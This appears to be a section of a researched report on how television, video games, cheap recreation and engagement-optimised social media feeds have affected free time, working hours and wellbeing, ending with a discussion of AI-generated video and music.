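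None of these experiments compared watching videos with doing something else, so they do not show that screens make people more bored than they would otherwise be. The students in Wilson's experiment who could read, browse or listen to music were much happier than those with only their thoughts, and Tam and Inzlicht expect playing games or exercising to relieve boredom. Experiments in which people give up social media for weeks are a better guide to the overall effect of screens.

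If the results for students hold in everyday life, someone with a free afternoon would be slightly less bored by one long film than by two hours of clips. But she would probably choose the clips, since most of the students wanted to be able to skip and expected to enjoy that more.

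## What did television and video games do to free time and work?

Television and video games changed the free time of whole countries, a much larger shift than having students skip through videos for ten minutes in a laboratory. Researchers have used the arrival of television and games to study what people gave up to make time for them and whether people worked less as a result.

### What television replaced

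Television spread across the United States from the late 1940s. By the mid-1960s, Americans watched an average of an hour and a half a day, according to *Leisure-Enhancing Technological Change* (Rachel, 2022). They now watch about 18 hours a week. Ramey and Francis estimate that leisure grew by only four or five hours a week over the whole twentieth century. Even if Americans spent all of that extra time on television, about 13 hours of their weekly viewing must have replaced other free-time activities.

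Television may well have taken time from radio, reading, the cinema and visits to friends. But the national diary surveys that economists rely on begin in 1965, when most American homes already had a set, so they cannot show how people spent their time just before buying one.

In 1973 the psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams heard about a Canadian town that had no television reception but would soon get it. She and her colleagues studied the town, which they called Notel, that year and again two years later, along with two similar towns that already had television. Unitel received the Canadian public broadcaster, CBC, and Multitel received CBC and the three big American networks. Williams reported the results in *Telecommunications in Transcultural Perspective* (1980), a conference volume edited by Steinbring and Granzberg.

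To measure community life, the team listed every public place and event in each town, from the ice rink to a rug-weaving bee, and asked residents which they had taken part in over the past year and what they had done there. The last two rows of the table show the average number of "entries" (instances of taking part) for the 481 people who answered both times.

| | Notel | Unitel | Multitel |
|---|---|---|---|
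| Median hours of television a week, 1973 | 0 | 21 | 23 |
| Median hours two years later | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Entries per person, 1973 | 65.3 | 50.1 | 44.7 |
| Entries per person two years later | 50.2 | 46.6 | 41.2 |

Within two years, people in Notel were watching as much television as everyone else. Their participation fell by about 15 entries, compared with 3.5 in each of the other towns. If participation in Notel would otherwise have fallen by the same amount as in the other towns, television reduced it by nearly 12 entries, or 18 per cent.

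After television arrived in Notel, the number of clubs and events on offer rose slightly, but people went to fewer of them. Participation in sport fell the most. Before television, people over 55 in Notel had been more active than people of the same age in the other towns, but afterwards their participation fell with age as it did elsewhere. Williams suggested that young people in a town without television may see more of their older neighbours.

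Her colleagues also asked children to think of unusual uses for objects such as a newspaper. Before television arrived, Notel's children gave more answers than those in the other towns, but two years later this advantage had gone. The tester had the impression that many of the earlier answers came from things the children had tried in play. Children who were learning to read when television arrived also read less well than earlier pupils of the same age, while those who could already read well seemed to lose nothing.

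Only one town gained television, and something else could have changed there. A road between Notel and Unitel improved at about the same time, though Williams did not think it mattered much. The questionnaire also counted activities rather than hours, so it cannot show where all 25 hours of viewing came from. Even so, the study is fairly good evidence that television replaced some active and sociable pastimes as well as other ways of sitting at home.

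In the same volume, Norma Forbes and Walter Lonner report that television seemed to bring families together in rural Alaskan villages. Adults in villages without television appeared to expect more benefits and fewer drawbacks from it than adults who already had it.

### Television and civic life

In *Bowling Alone* (2000), the political scientist Robert Putnam made the much broader claim that television had played a major part in the decline of clubs, associations and other organised groups in the United States. People who watch a lot of television do tend to join fewer groups, but they may watch because they have few friends or dislike meetings. Olken (2009), in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, points out that Putnam acknowledged how little evidence there was on cause and effect, and relied on only the Notel study to establish it.

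Olken's larger study covered more than 600 villages on Java, in Indonesia, where mountains block television signals to some villages but not to others nearby. For each extra channel a village could receive, people watched seven more minutes of television a day. They also listened to seven more minutes of radio, probably because places with good television reception usually have good radio reception too. Villages had about 7 per cent fewer social groups for each extra channel, and the typical adult took part in about 4 per cent fewer kinds of activity. People did not make up for this by meeting informally, and they reported trusting others less.

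Villages with good reception might have differed in other ways, so Olken also looked at the spread of private television across Indonesia after 1993. He compared how participation changed in places that gained more channels and places that gained fewer. Each new channel reduced the chance that a person had taken part in any social organisation in the previous three months by 2.4 percentage points.

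Putnam had also argued earlier that communities with weaker social ties are governed worse. Olken could test this because every village in his sample was building a road with public money and holding meetings to supervise the work. Fewer people came to these meetings where television reception was better. But just as many people spoke, so those who stayed home seem mostly to have been people who would have only listened. Villagers were also no less likely to discuss corruption or act on problems. Engineers who estimated what each road should have cost found no sign that more money had gone missing where reception was better.

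What people watch may matter as much as how long they watch. Until 1958, Canadian households could receive either public or private television, but not both. The economist Bühler found that television's arrival reduced voter turnout only in districts with public television, which carried mainly national content. Private stations covered more local matters, and politicians from districts with private stations were more likely to speak up for their constituents in Parliament. If television discouraged voting simply by using up people's time, both kinds should have reduced turnout.

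Putnam was therefore probably right that television can draw people away from organised groups. There is much weaker evidence that this made communities worse at running their own affairs. Neither Notel nor Java can show how much of the American decline television caused.

### Did television persuade people to stop working?

Better entertainment makes free time more attractive, so it could lead people to work less even if their wages and savings stay the same. Fenton and Koenig (2025) tested this in *Labor Supply and Entertainment Innovations*, using Social Security records from the 1940s and 1950s. Regulators controlled when television stations could open in different parts of the United States, so Fenton and Koenig could compare people who got a station early with similar people who had to wait.

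After a television station opened, the share of people over 50 who had a job fell by about 0.3 percentage points, according to the American Economic Association's summary *Entertainment technology and work behavior* (2025). Most of those who stopped working had retired. Fenton and Koenig estimate that people retired about two months earlier on average. Among people under 50, the fall was about a third as large and too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

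This is a small effect for what may have been the century's biggest change in home entertainment. Of every thousand people over 50, about three stopped working because of a new television station. Most of them could soon have retired anyway, and television gave them a little more reason to do so. A 35-year-old with a family to feed still needed wages. Most people probably watched in the evenings, when they would not have been at work. But Fenton and Koenig studied only whether people worked at all, so they could have missed people who kept their jobs and turned down overtime.

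### How to recognise a leisure luxury

In the 2000s, some economists began to suspect that video games were having a stronger effect on young men. American men aged 21 to 30 were working less and spending more time on games and other computer leisure. This could have happened because games had improved, or because young men had lost their jobs and had more time to fill. Aguiar, Bils and colleagues developed a way to tell these explanations apart in *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (2021).

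A leisure luxury is an activity whose share of free time grows as total free time grows. The idea comes from the study of household budgets. As families get richer, they spend a smaller share of their money on basic food and a larger share on luxuries such as restaurant meals. Similarly, a person with few free hours may spend most of them on meals, rest and family, and take up less pressing activities only when she has more time.

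Economists measure this with an elasticity, the percentage by which time spent on an activity rises when total leisure rises by 1 per cent. An activity with an elasticity above 1 is a leisure luxury. Aguiar and colleagues estimated these elasticities by comparing groups of men who differed in schooling, industry and state. The recession that began in 2007 left some groups with much more free time than others. The method assumes that a construction worker who lost his job did not develop a new taste for games at the same time.

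The elasticity can help show whether games have improved. Suppose a man has 60 hours of leisure a week, plays games for three of them, and has an elasticity of 2.5 for games. If his leisure grows by 4 per cent, his gaming should grow by 10 per cent, to 3.3 hours. If he actually plays for four hours, his extra free time explains only 0.3 of the additional hour. The other 0.7 suggests that games have become more attractive to him.

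The table gives the estimates for young men. The last column shows how they would probably spend another hour of leisure. Each figure is the hours spent on that activity in 2014–17 multiplied by its elasticity, then scaled so that the column adds up to sixty minutes (apart from rounding).

| Activity | Hours a week, 2004–7 | Hours a week, 2014–17 | Elasticity | Minutes of an extra hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
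| Games and other computer leisure | 3.3 | 6.1 | 2.48 | 14 |
| Television and films | 17.4 | 15.8 | 1.19 | 17 |
| Hobbies, sport, reading and other leisure | 8.3 | 8.0 | 0.97 | 7 |
| Sleep, meals and personal care beyond seven hours a day | 24.3 | 26.0 | 0.76 | 18 |
| Socialising | 7.8 | 7.6 | 0.46 | 3 |

People would spend about half of the extra hour on screens and three minutes of it with friends. This fits the diary comparison of Americans with and without jobs, and gives some support to the fear that media would absorb time freed by AI. By these figures, though, nearly half of the hour would go to sleep, meals, hobbies and sport.

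The calculation works only for small changes in leisure, and the elasticity for computer leisure is uncertain. When Aguiar and colleagues compared men only with others from the same industry, the estimate fell from 2.48 to 1.53, which would reduce the screens' share of the hour from 31 minutes to 26. Computer leisure was less of a luxury for women and older men, with elasticities between 1.4 and 1.8. Many of the young men with the most free time had lost their jobs in a recession, so they may have had less money and company than people living on an AI dividend would.

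### Did games keep young men from working?

Aguiar and colleagues estimated how much games had improved by comparing them with sleep, meals and personal care, activities that had hardly changed. Young men spent about 7 per cent more time on these in 2014–17 than in 2004–7. Given the two elasticities, a gain in free time large enough to cause that rise should also have increased computer leisure from 3.3 hours a week to about 4.1, but it reached 6.1. Aguiar and colleagues attribute the remaining two hours to better technology, such as consoles and games that let people play together online.

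They then estimated how much this improvement raised the value of an hour of free time:

rise in the value of free time = 0.078 × 38.3% ÷ 1.19 ≈ 2.5%

Here 0.078 is the share of young men's leisure that goes to computers, and 38.3 per cent is the rise in computer time that extra leisure cannot explain, measured in logarithms. The 1.19 describes how strongly people change their total leisure when its value changes. If free time becomes 2.5 per cent more valuable, a job becomes less attractive, much as it would if the wage fell by 2.5 per cent. Earlier research suggests that a 1 per cent change in wages changes hours of work by about 0.86 per cent, so:

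fall in hours of work = 0.86 × 2.5% ≈ 2.2%

That is about fifty minutes a week. Young men's market work fell by 1.8 hours, from 38.4 to 36.6, so better computer leisure could explain nearly half of the fall. It could also explain almost three-quarters of the difference between that fall and the much smaller one among men aged 31 to 55.

The published article's main estimate is a fall of 2.2 per cent, but other versions of the research give different figures. Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2017), in a working paper with the same title, estimated a fall of 1.5 to 3.0 per cent, or 38 to 79 per cent of the difference from older men. Aguiar and colleagues give 3.2 per cent in an abstract on Mark Aguiar's website. In the article, changing two assumptions produces estimates from 1.5 to 5.2 per cent. Sampling error alone means the true effect could be below half a per cent or as high as 4 per cent.

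One objection is that the jobs disappeared first and games filled the free time. Aguiar and colleagues agree for the recession itself. They estimate that better computer leisure explains only about a tenth of the roughly 10 per cent fall in young men's working hours between 2007–8 and 2009–10, and they attribute the rest to weak demand for workers or to other causes. Young men without jobs also increased their computer leisure most, from 5.4 hours a week to 12.

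However, unemployment cannot easily explain the whole rise in gaming. Employed young men also increased their computer leisure, from 3.0 hours a week to 4.9. Among all young men, time spent on television, socialising and other pastimes fell slightly even though they had more leisure. If games had only filled the extra time, time spent on those other activities should have risen too. Young men do not seem to have just swapped television for games either. On days with major televised sport, Americans watched about eleven more minutes of television but spent no less time on games.

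A more serious problem is that the method treats any general shift in taste towards computers as an improvement in the technology. Men over 30 could buy the same consoles, but their computer leisure stayed at 2.1 hours a week, and by the same calculation their technology got slightly worse. A more plausible explanation is that young men had grown up with games and had friends who played them. Some may also have started playing more while they were out of work and then found it hard to stop, or enjoyed it more as they got better at it. Aguiar and colleagues recognise that habits like these could keep people from returning to work after a recession, but they cannot tell from their data whether this happened.

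Because the diaries do not separate video games from board games, Aguiar and colleagues admit that they could have discovered a boom in Scrabble.

Games therefore probably reduced young men's work a little, but the estimate depends on too many assumptions to be precise. Even if the estimate is right, the average young man lost less than an hour of work a week and still worked more than 36 hours.

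### Cheaper entertainment and shorter hours

If better games can reduce working hours, cheaper recreation might too. The real price of recreation in the United States has fallen by more than half since 1900. Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2020), in *Cheap Thrills*, note that a ticket to a silent film in 1919 cost about as much, after inflation, as a month of video streaming does now. They used data from 42 countries to test whether working hours had fallen faster where recreation prices had fallen faster.

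In their model, people choose how much to work, how much to spend on recreation and how much to spend on everything else. Leaving out a constant that covers other trends, their average estimates give:

yearly growth in hours = −0.44 × growth in wages + 0.24 × growth in recreation prices

After inflation, wages across these countries grew by 2.45 per cent a year and recreation prices fell by 1.48 per cent. Higher wages would therefore have reduced working hours by about 1.1 per cent a year, and cheaper recreation by about 0.36 per cent, or about a third as much.

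Together, the two effects would have reduced hours per person by about 1.4 per cent a year, but hours actually fell by only 0.32 per cent a year. Something else must have raised them by about 1.1 per cent a year, and Kopytov and colleagues suggest that women's move into paid work was part of it. The model represents this increase as a constant. Because the constant is so large, it is hard to be sure how much of the fall in hours was due to recreation. Adding the price of household goods such as appliances to the model also reduced the estimated effect of recreation prices by more than a third.

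American men are a simpler case, because women's move into paid work does not directly affect their figures. Since 1979 men's working hours have fallen by about 0.25 per cent a year. Their typical weekly earnings, after inflation, have hardly changed, so higher pay cannot explain the fall. Recreation prices fell by 0.7 per cent a year, which would reduce hours by 0.17 per cent a year, or about 70 per cent of the decline. But this calculation applies an estimate from many countries to one group in one country, and leaves out changes such as the loss of factory jobs.

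Kopytov and colleagues also offer an explanation for why less educated people in the United States gained free time although their wages grew slowly. Less educated people spend more of their recreation budget on televisions and other audio and video goods, which have become much cheaper, while graduates spend more on admissions, lessons and club memberships, which have become more expensive. The pattern held when the researchers used only the changes in wages and prices that came from national trends, which makes it less likely that people's choices about work caused those changes.

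Earlier studies disagree about how much cheaper recreation reduced working hours. Kopytov and colleagues cite John Owen, who attributed a quarter of the fall in American hours between 1900 and 1961 to it, and Guillaume Vandenbroucke, who attributed only 7 per cent of the fall between 1900 and 1950 to it. Both thought higher wages mattered much more.

### Entertainment that costs nothing

Price indexes miss much of the entertainment that people get free, such as broadcast television and social media. Companies supply it because advertisers pay them for the audience's time and attention. Rachel built a model of an economy with such products, in which a person's satisfaction is:

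satisfaction = log(c) + M^ζ × (1 − h)

Here c is her spending, h is the share of her available time that she works, and 1 − h is her leisure. M stands for leisure technology, which Rachel measures as the number of free products available, such as channels, websites and apps. The exponent ζ (zeta) sets how much a wider choice of these products adds to the value of an hour of leisure, and if ζ is zero, it adds nothing.

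As in the earlier model of wages and unearned income, a little more work is worth w/c to her, where w is her wage. It now costs her leisure worth M^ζ. Setting the two equal and multiplying both sides by h gives:

h = Φ × M^(−ζ)

Here Φ (phi) is wh/c, her earnings divided by her spending. In the long run, earnings and spending grow at the same rate, so Φ stays constant. A higher wage then leaves her hours unchanged, and only better leisure technology reduces them:

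yearly fall in hours = ζ × yearly growth in M

Rachel sets ζ at 0.33. If the number of free products doubled, a forty-hour week would shrink to about 32 hours. In his model, M eventually grows by about 1.2 per cent a year, so hours fall by 0.4 per cent a year. Over a century, a forty-hour week would become:

40 × 0.996^100 ≈ 27 hours

The 0.4 per cent is the historical rate at which hours have fallen, and Rachel chose ζ to match it. His calculation therefore shows that free entertainment could explain the whole trend, but not that it does. Hours were already falling long before broadcasting, and unions, laws and pensions explain much of the decline. Fenton and Koenig's results are also hard to reconcile with the model, because Rachel dates the start of this economy to the spread of television around 1950. If free entertainment had such a strong effect on work, the first television stations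 should have changed the behaviour of more than a few older workers. Some of the effect could have come through shorter hours, which Fenton and Koenig did not measure.

Economic growth also slows in the model, because people who work less do less research and some researchers move from other industries to leisure products. With Rachel's chosen values, long-run productivity growth falls from 2 to 1.2 per cent a year. He argues that this could account for up to half of the slowdown in productivity growth over the past seventy years, even though providing free leisure products costs less than 1 per cent of national income. A small industry can have such a large effect because millions of people can use the same programme or app at once.

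### Would the market supply too much of it?

A company that gives its product away earns money from advertisers, so it has no direct reason to care how much users value it. Suppose a service would cost $10 million a year to run and attract 10 million users:

| | Value to each user | Value to all users | Advertising revenue | Would a company supply it? | Is it worth its cost to users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
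| Service A | $5 | $50 million | $8 million | No | Yes |
| Service B | $0.20 | $2 million | $15 million | Yes | No |

The market supplies too little if many services are like A, and too much if many are like B. In Rachel's model, the amount of work that goes into free products depends on how much firms want to advertise, not on how much people enjoy the products.

Rachel thinks the market is more likely to supply too few free digital products than too many, because advertising pays for only a small industry, while other research suggests that people value these products highly. In his model, the market supplies too many only when people hardly care about them. Subscriptions could solve the problem under ideal conditions, because companies would have to offer something users thought worth paying for.

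His model treats the advertising as harmless. In it, firms advertise to take customers from each other, their efforts cancel out, and nobody minds seeing the adverts. A viewer who found them annoying, or who bought things she later regretted, would get less from the service than the model assumes.

The model also assumes that people spend as much time on these products as they want to. In the model, someone who means to watch one episode but watches four has chosen all four, and a company that gets her to watch a fifth has improved its product. If many people use free media more than they intend to, the market could supply too much of it even though they say they value it highly.

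## How do online platforms hold attention, and do users want to spend that time?

In a 1971 essay about designing organisations, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (Conversable Economist, *economics of information overload thoughts from herb simon*, 2015). Information takes attention to absorb, so people with more to read and watch have to choose more carefully. Social media companies now make much of that choice for their users and sell the attention they attract to advertisers. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) cites an estimate that over five billion people use social media, for an average of more than two hours a day.

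Rachel's model of free entertainment assumed that people spend as much time on it as they want to. Experiments suggest that they want to spend most of that time, but not all of it.

### How a feed chooses what to show

Engagement optimisation means choosing what to show each user by predicting what will keep that user watching, clicking or returning. A video app, for example, records how long a user watches each video, whether she likes it or comments, and whether she scrolls past. A statistical model trained on many people's records predicts what she would do with each video she could see next. The app combines these predictions into a score for each video, shows her the videos with the highest scores, and records her response. Engineers then retrain the model on the new records.

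Platforms also run A/B tests, in which a random group of users gets a changed version of the app. If a company's goal is engagement, it keeps the changes that make people use the app more.

Suppose a system gives 10 points for a like, 20 for a comment and 0.1 for each second of viewing, and multiplies each by its prediction:

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Expected viewing | Score |
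|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cookery lesson | 10% | 1% | 30 seconds | 4.2 |
| Two strangers arguing | 4% | 6% | 45 seconds | 6.1 |

The platform shows the argument first, although she is less likely to say she liked it. The score doesn't measure whether she will be glad she watched. Many apps have a "Not interested" button, but Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, cite research suggesting that pressing it often seems to make little difference.

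### How longer sessions can leave people worse off

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that this method can go wrong even if a company wants to make its users happy. They compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

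Their model gives each user two selves. The impulsive self responds only to the video she has just seen. With probability p, it wants another, and she watches the next one without stopping to think. Otherwise her reflective self decides whether to go on. It gets a value of v from each video while she is still interested, and gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each video, there is a probability q that she is still interested. Her reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, knowing that she may find it hard to stop. On average:

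videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to her = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each equation covers the videos she wanted to watch. The second covers those she watches after she has had enough, which take up her time without benefiting her.

Imagine someone who opens an app at bedtime and wants to watch about ten videos (q = 0.9). Each is worth 1.5 points to her, and the sleep she gives up for it is worth 1. As the videos become harder to stop watching, her evening changes like this:

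| Chance that one video leads straight to the next (p) | Videos watched | Videos she did not want | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 50% | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| 75% | 13 | 3 | 2 |
| 83% | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| 90% | None, as she stays away | None | 0 |

A company that measures only watch time would count every step from 10 videos to 15 as an improvement. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p can change, the content that keeps people longest always leaves them with no benefit. If p moves beyond that point, the user quits abruptly, which could explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

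However, more gripping videos may also be better. Suppose the value of each video rose steadily with p, gaining 0.4 points as p went from 0 to 100 per cent. Her benefit would then rise from 5 to 6 as p went from 0 to 50 per cent, then fall to zero at about 90 per cent, when she would be watching nearly 19 videos. The company could not tell from the length of her visits whether it was still making her better off.

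Kleinberg and colleagues do not apply the model to extra free time, but it suggests that people would have less reason to stay away from an app they find hard to close if they valued the time it took up less. For example, if she no longer had to get up for work, the time she gave up for each video might be worth only 0.5 points. She would then open the app even when p was 90 per cent, and the most gripping feed she would put up with would hold her for 30 videos instead of 15.

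Kleinberg and colleagues treat what users want on reflection as what they really want, which is debatable. Someone may plan to spend the evening reading a novel but enjoy watching videos more. The researchers also assume that users know how long they are likely to keep watching once they open an app. Users who underestimate this may keep opening an app that leaves them worse off.

### How much of their phone use would people give up?

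Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment in 2020 to measure the gap between what people plan and what they do. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements. An app on each person's phone recorded the time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the researchers grouped as social media.

For three weeks, the researchers paid one randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the apps. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Six weeks after the payments ended, its members were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group, which suggests that part of the use was habit.

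The researchers also let some people set daily limits on each app, to take effect the next day. The limits were optional, and 89 per cent of people set at least one. Over twelve weeks, use among those offered the limits was 22 minutes a day, or about 16 per cent, lower than in the comparison group. On average, people were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to do.

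Allcott and colleagues put these results into a model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day. By this estimate, people would still choose to spend about an hour and three-quarters a day on the apps without those problems.

Participants varied widely around the average. Self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22 per cent of them and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. About 42 per cent did not want to change how long they used their phones, while about 40 per cent wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth.

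The 31 per cent figure depends on the model, since the limits reduced use by only about half as much. But the limits may not have removed the whole self-control problem, because some people could override them. The original article, *Digital Addiction* (2022), also found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems, so some may have set their limits too high. The estimate rose when the researchers adjusted the sample to look more like the American population. They collected the data early in the pandemic, before short videos had spread to most platforms, so the share could well be different now.

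The experiment also gives a rough idea of how much phone use could be missing from time diaries. The estimate of 48 minutes, or 31 per cent, implies that the participants used the six kinds of app for about 155 minutes a day. In the American Time Use Survey for 2025, people reported only 37 minutes a day of games and computer use for leisure. Diaries miss most of the phone use that happens during meals and other activities, but much of the gap has other explanations. The participants were recruited through Facebook advertisements, so they probably used these apps more than most people, and some of their browsing was probably for work. Because phone use overlaps with other activities, two hours of it does not mean two hours less of everything else.

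### Overuse and value

People can use social media more than they would like and still be glad it exists. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year. They also cite estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year beyond what they pay. Researchers usually estimate this value by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up a platform for a while.

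*Auctioning Attention on Social Networks* (Lee and Sundaram, 2026) uses a model to show how a user can stay on a feed longer than is best for her and still benefit from it. Each post drains her more than the last, and she may give that drain too little weight when deciding whether to continue. Suppose every post interests her as much as possible, and she would do best to stop after 101. If she gives the drain only half its true weight, she will read 142. The last 41 posts lose her about 29 per cent of what she gained from the first 101, but she is still much better off than if she had read none.

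### What people do when they leave Facebook or Instagram

The largest experiment on giving up social media took place before the American presidential election of 2020. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) worked with researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms, to study 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a random 27 per cent of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks. The rest, who served as the control group, were offered $25 to do so for one week.

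People who left Facebook for the full six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. These effects are small. Leaving Facebook would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of emotional wellbeing to about the 52nd. The average psychological intervention, such as a course of therapy or mindfulness training, has an effect four to seven times as large.

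The Instagram effect was larger among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 standard deviations. This fits common fears about Instagram and young women, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, so the result needs to be replicated.

About a quarter of the participants let the researchers track their phones. Among them, those who left Facebook spent 37 minutes a day less on it, but about three-quarters of that time went to other apps, so their total time on apps fell by only nine minutes. Those who left Instagram spent 20 minutes a day less on it, and all of that time went to other apps. TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat, Twitter and web browsers each gained a few minutes.

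An earlier experiment by Allcott and others, published in 2020, had seemed to show that people who left Facebook spent much more of the freed time offline, but it relied on self-reports. The tracking data suggest that people who give up one app mostly use others on their phones instead, at least over a few weeks. The newer experiment therefore mostly compares Facebook and Instagram with other apps, and provides little evidence on whether people would be happier with less screen time overall.

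The 2020 experiment with payments and limits comes closer to answering that question, because it covered six kinds of app at once. The group that cut its use by 56 minutes a day improved by 0.09 standard deviations on an index of wellbeing. The gain came mainly from better concentration and less distraction. Happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety showed no clear change.

Noah Castelo and colleagues went further in a trial published as *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health, and subjective well-being* (2025). They asked 467 iPhone users to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Calls and text messages still worked, and people could go online on a computer. One group started at once and the other two weeks later, so the researchers could compare them. Average phone use fell from over five hours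 a day to under three. People concentrated better, and reported better mental health and greater wellbeing. They also said they spent more time exercising, being outdoors and seeing other people in person.

This trial is the most encouraging evidence that people would find better things to do with their time if their phones were less absorbing. But everyone in it had volunteered to give up mobile internet and knew what the researchers hoped to find. Only about a quarter of these volunteers kept the block on for at least ten of the fourteen days, which suggests that people who want to use their phones less find it hard, even with help.

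### Why people stay on platforms they wish did not exist

In all these experiments, the participants changed their behaviour while their friends mostly carried on as before. A student who quits Instagram alone may miss invitations and jokes, but wouldn't miss anything on it if everyone quit together. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues tested how much this matters to American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025).

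In a 2023 working paper, researchers asked college students how much money they would need to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram accounts for four weeks while other students stayed on. They then asked what it would be worth to have other students at their college deactivate at the same time. They used real payments to give students a reason to answer honestly. The average user needed $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram while others stayed, but was willing to pay $28 to have everyone, themselves included, leave TikTok and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram.

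Bursztyn and colleagues argue that much of the $59 is compensation for being left out, which users would not need if the platform did not exist. The usual way of valuing a platform would count the whole amount as a benefit. Their argument weakens the estimates of $50 billion or more, since most of them also measure what one person would need to be paid to leave while others stay. The students' answers may not apply to older people, who depend less on one app for their social lives, and four weeks without TikTok is a smaller change than a world without it.

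Allcott and colleagues suggest that this trap and poor self-control could reinforce each other. If one person scrolls more than she means to, she posts and replies more, so her friends miss more by staying away. Their estimate of 31 per cent does not include this effect.

When people use smartphones or social media because their peers do, they need a way to cut back together rather than a lock on one person's phone. Wait Until 8th, an American campaign, asks parents to promise not to give their children smartphones until the end of eighth grade, when most are about 14. The promise takes effect only when at least ten families in the same grade have signed, so no child has to be the only one without a phone. At least 37 American states now restrict phones in schools, which has a similar effect for part of the day.

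### Is this the same panic as before?

The psychologist Amy Orben argued in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) that each new medium sets off much the same alarm. She gives the example of a doctor who studied children and concluded in 1941 that more than half of them were addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. On Orben's account, the public becomes worried about a new technology and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch, because they have no general theory of how media affect people. Before they can settle anything, attention moves to another new technology.

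Orben's own research gives less cause for alarm about the average effect. In 2019, she and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in their wellbeing. This is a correlation, so it neither proves nor rules out harm, and a small average could hide serious harm to a few people. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded one plaintiff $6 million in damages. Thousands of similar cases are pending, but a verdict about one person is weak evidence of how often such harm occurs.

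The history gives good reason to distrust alarming claims about a new medium, especially early ones, but some earlier worries had a basis. Television drew people away from clubs and sport in Notel and on Java, even if it did not ruin their communities. Radio broadcasters also could not detect that a particular child was about to switch off and then choose a programme to keep him listening.

Studies of average wellbeing also don't directly measure whether people want to spend their free time this way. Someone who watches videos for two hours a day may be no more depressed as a result, but still wish she had spent the time learning the piano.

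### What generative AI might add

Engagement optimisation normally chooses among things people have already made, but generative AI can make new ones cheaply, and could in principle make them for one viewer. Kleinberg and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their comparison with a party broke down because no host could engineer each potato chip to make a guest eat as many as possible. A system that wrote and filmed its own videos, and learned from each viewer's response, would come close to doing that. In their model, it would have far more ways to raise both p and v. Which it raised would depend on what the company rewarded it for.

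Feeds of AI-generated video already exist, with mixed success. According to Li and Banks, OpenAI's video generator Sora 2, whose clips flooded social media in late 2025, is now defunct, while Meta has a feed called Vibes. They also mention a one-minute AI-generated soap opera, viewed 186.5 million times, about a poor ginger cat whose partner leaves him for a rich white one. TikTok pays creators partly according to how widely their videos spread, which gives them a reason to make such videos in bulk.

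Li and Banks studied 516 Reddit posts and comments that used the term "AI slop", a dismissive name for low-quality AI-generated content. People complained about distorted bodies, nonsensical plots and scenes of animal cruelty, though some also found the videos entertaining. People who use the word "slop" probably already dislike this content, so these comments cannot show what most viewers think.

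Better figures exist for music, and they suggest that producing more of something does not guarantee it an audience. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that the streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, but that these tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. In 2025 up to 85 per cent of the streams of these tracks were fraudulent, typically because someone had used software to play them repeatedly and collect royalties. If that share has not changed, genuine listening to AI music could be less than half a per cent of all streams.

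Deezer received about 10,000 AI-generated tracks a day in early 2025, according to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026), and 75,000 a day by April 2026. Their share of streams was already between 1 and 3 per cent in April, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026), so the tracks added since then have not obviously brought in more listeners. In 2025 Deezer looked for signs of a new musical scene or a shift in young people's tastes and found neither, according to its researcher Moussallam, quoted by Michigan Public (2025).

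But these low figures may owe as much to Deezer's choices as to its listeners' tastes. Deezer labels AI-generated tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists, so hardly anyone comes across them by chance. The Star says that AI-generated bands have drawn millions of streams on Spotify from listeners who were not told how the music was made. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries that Deezer commissioned, 97 per cent could not tell two AI-generated songs from a human one. Upload counts are also a poor guide to attention, since most uploaded songs probably find few listeners, whether or not they are AI-generated.

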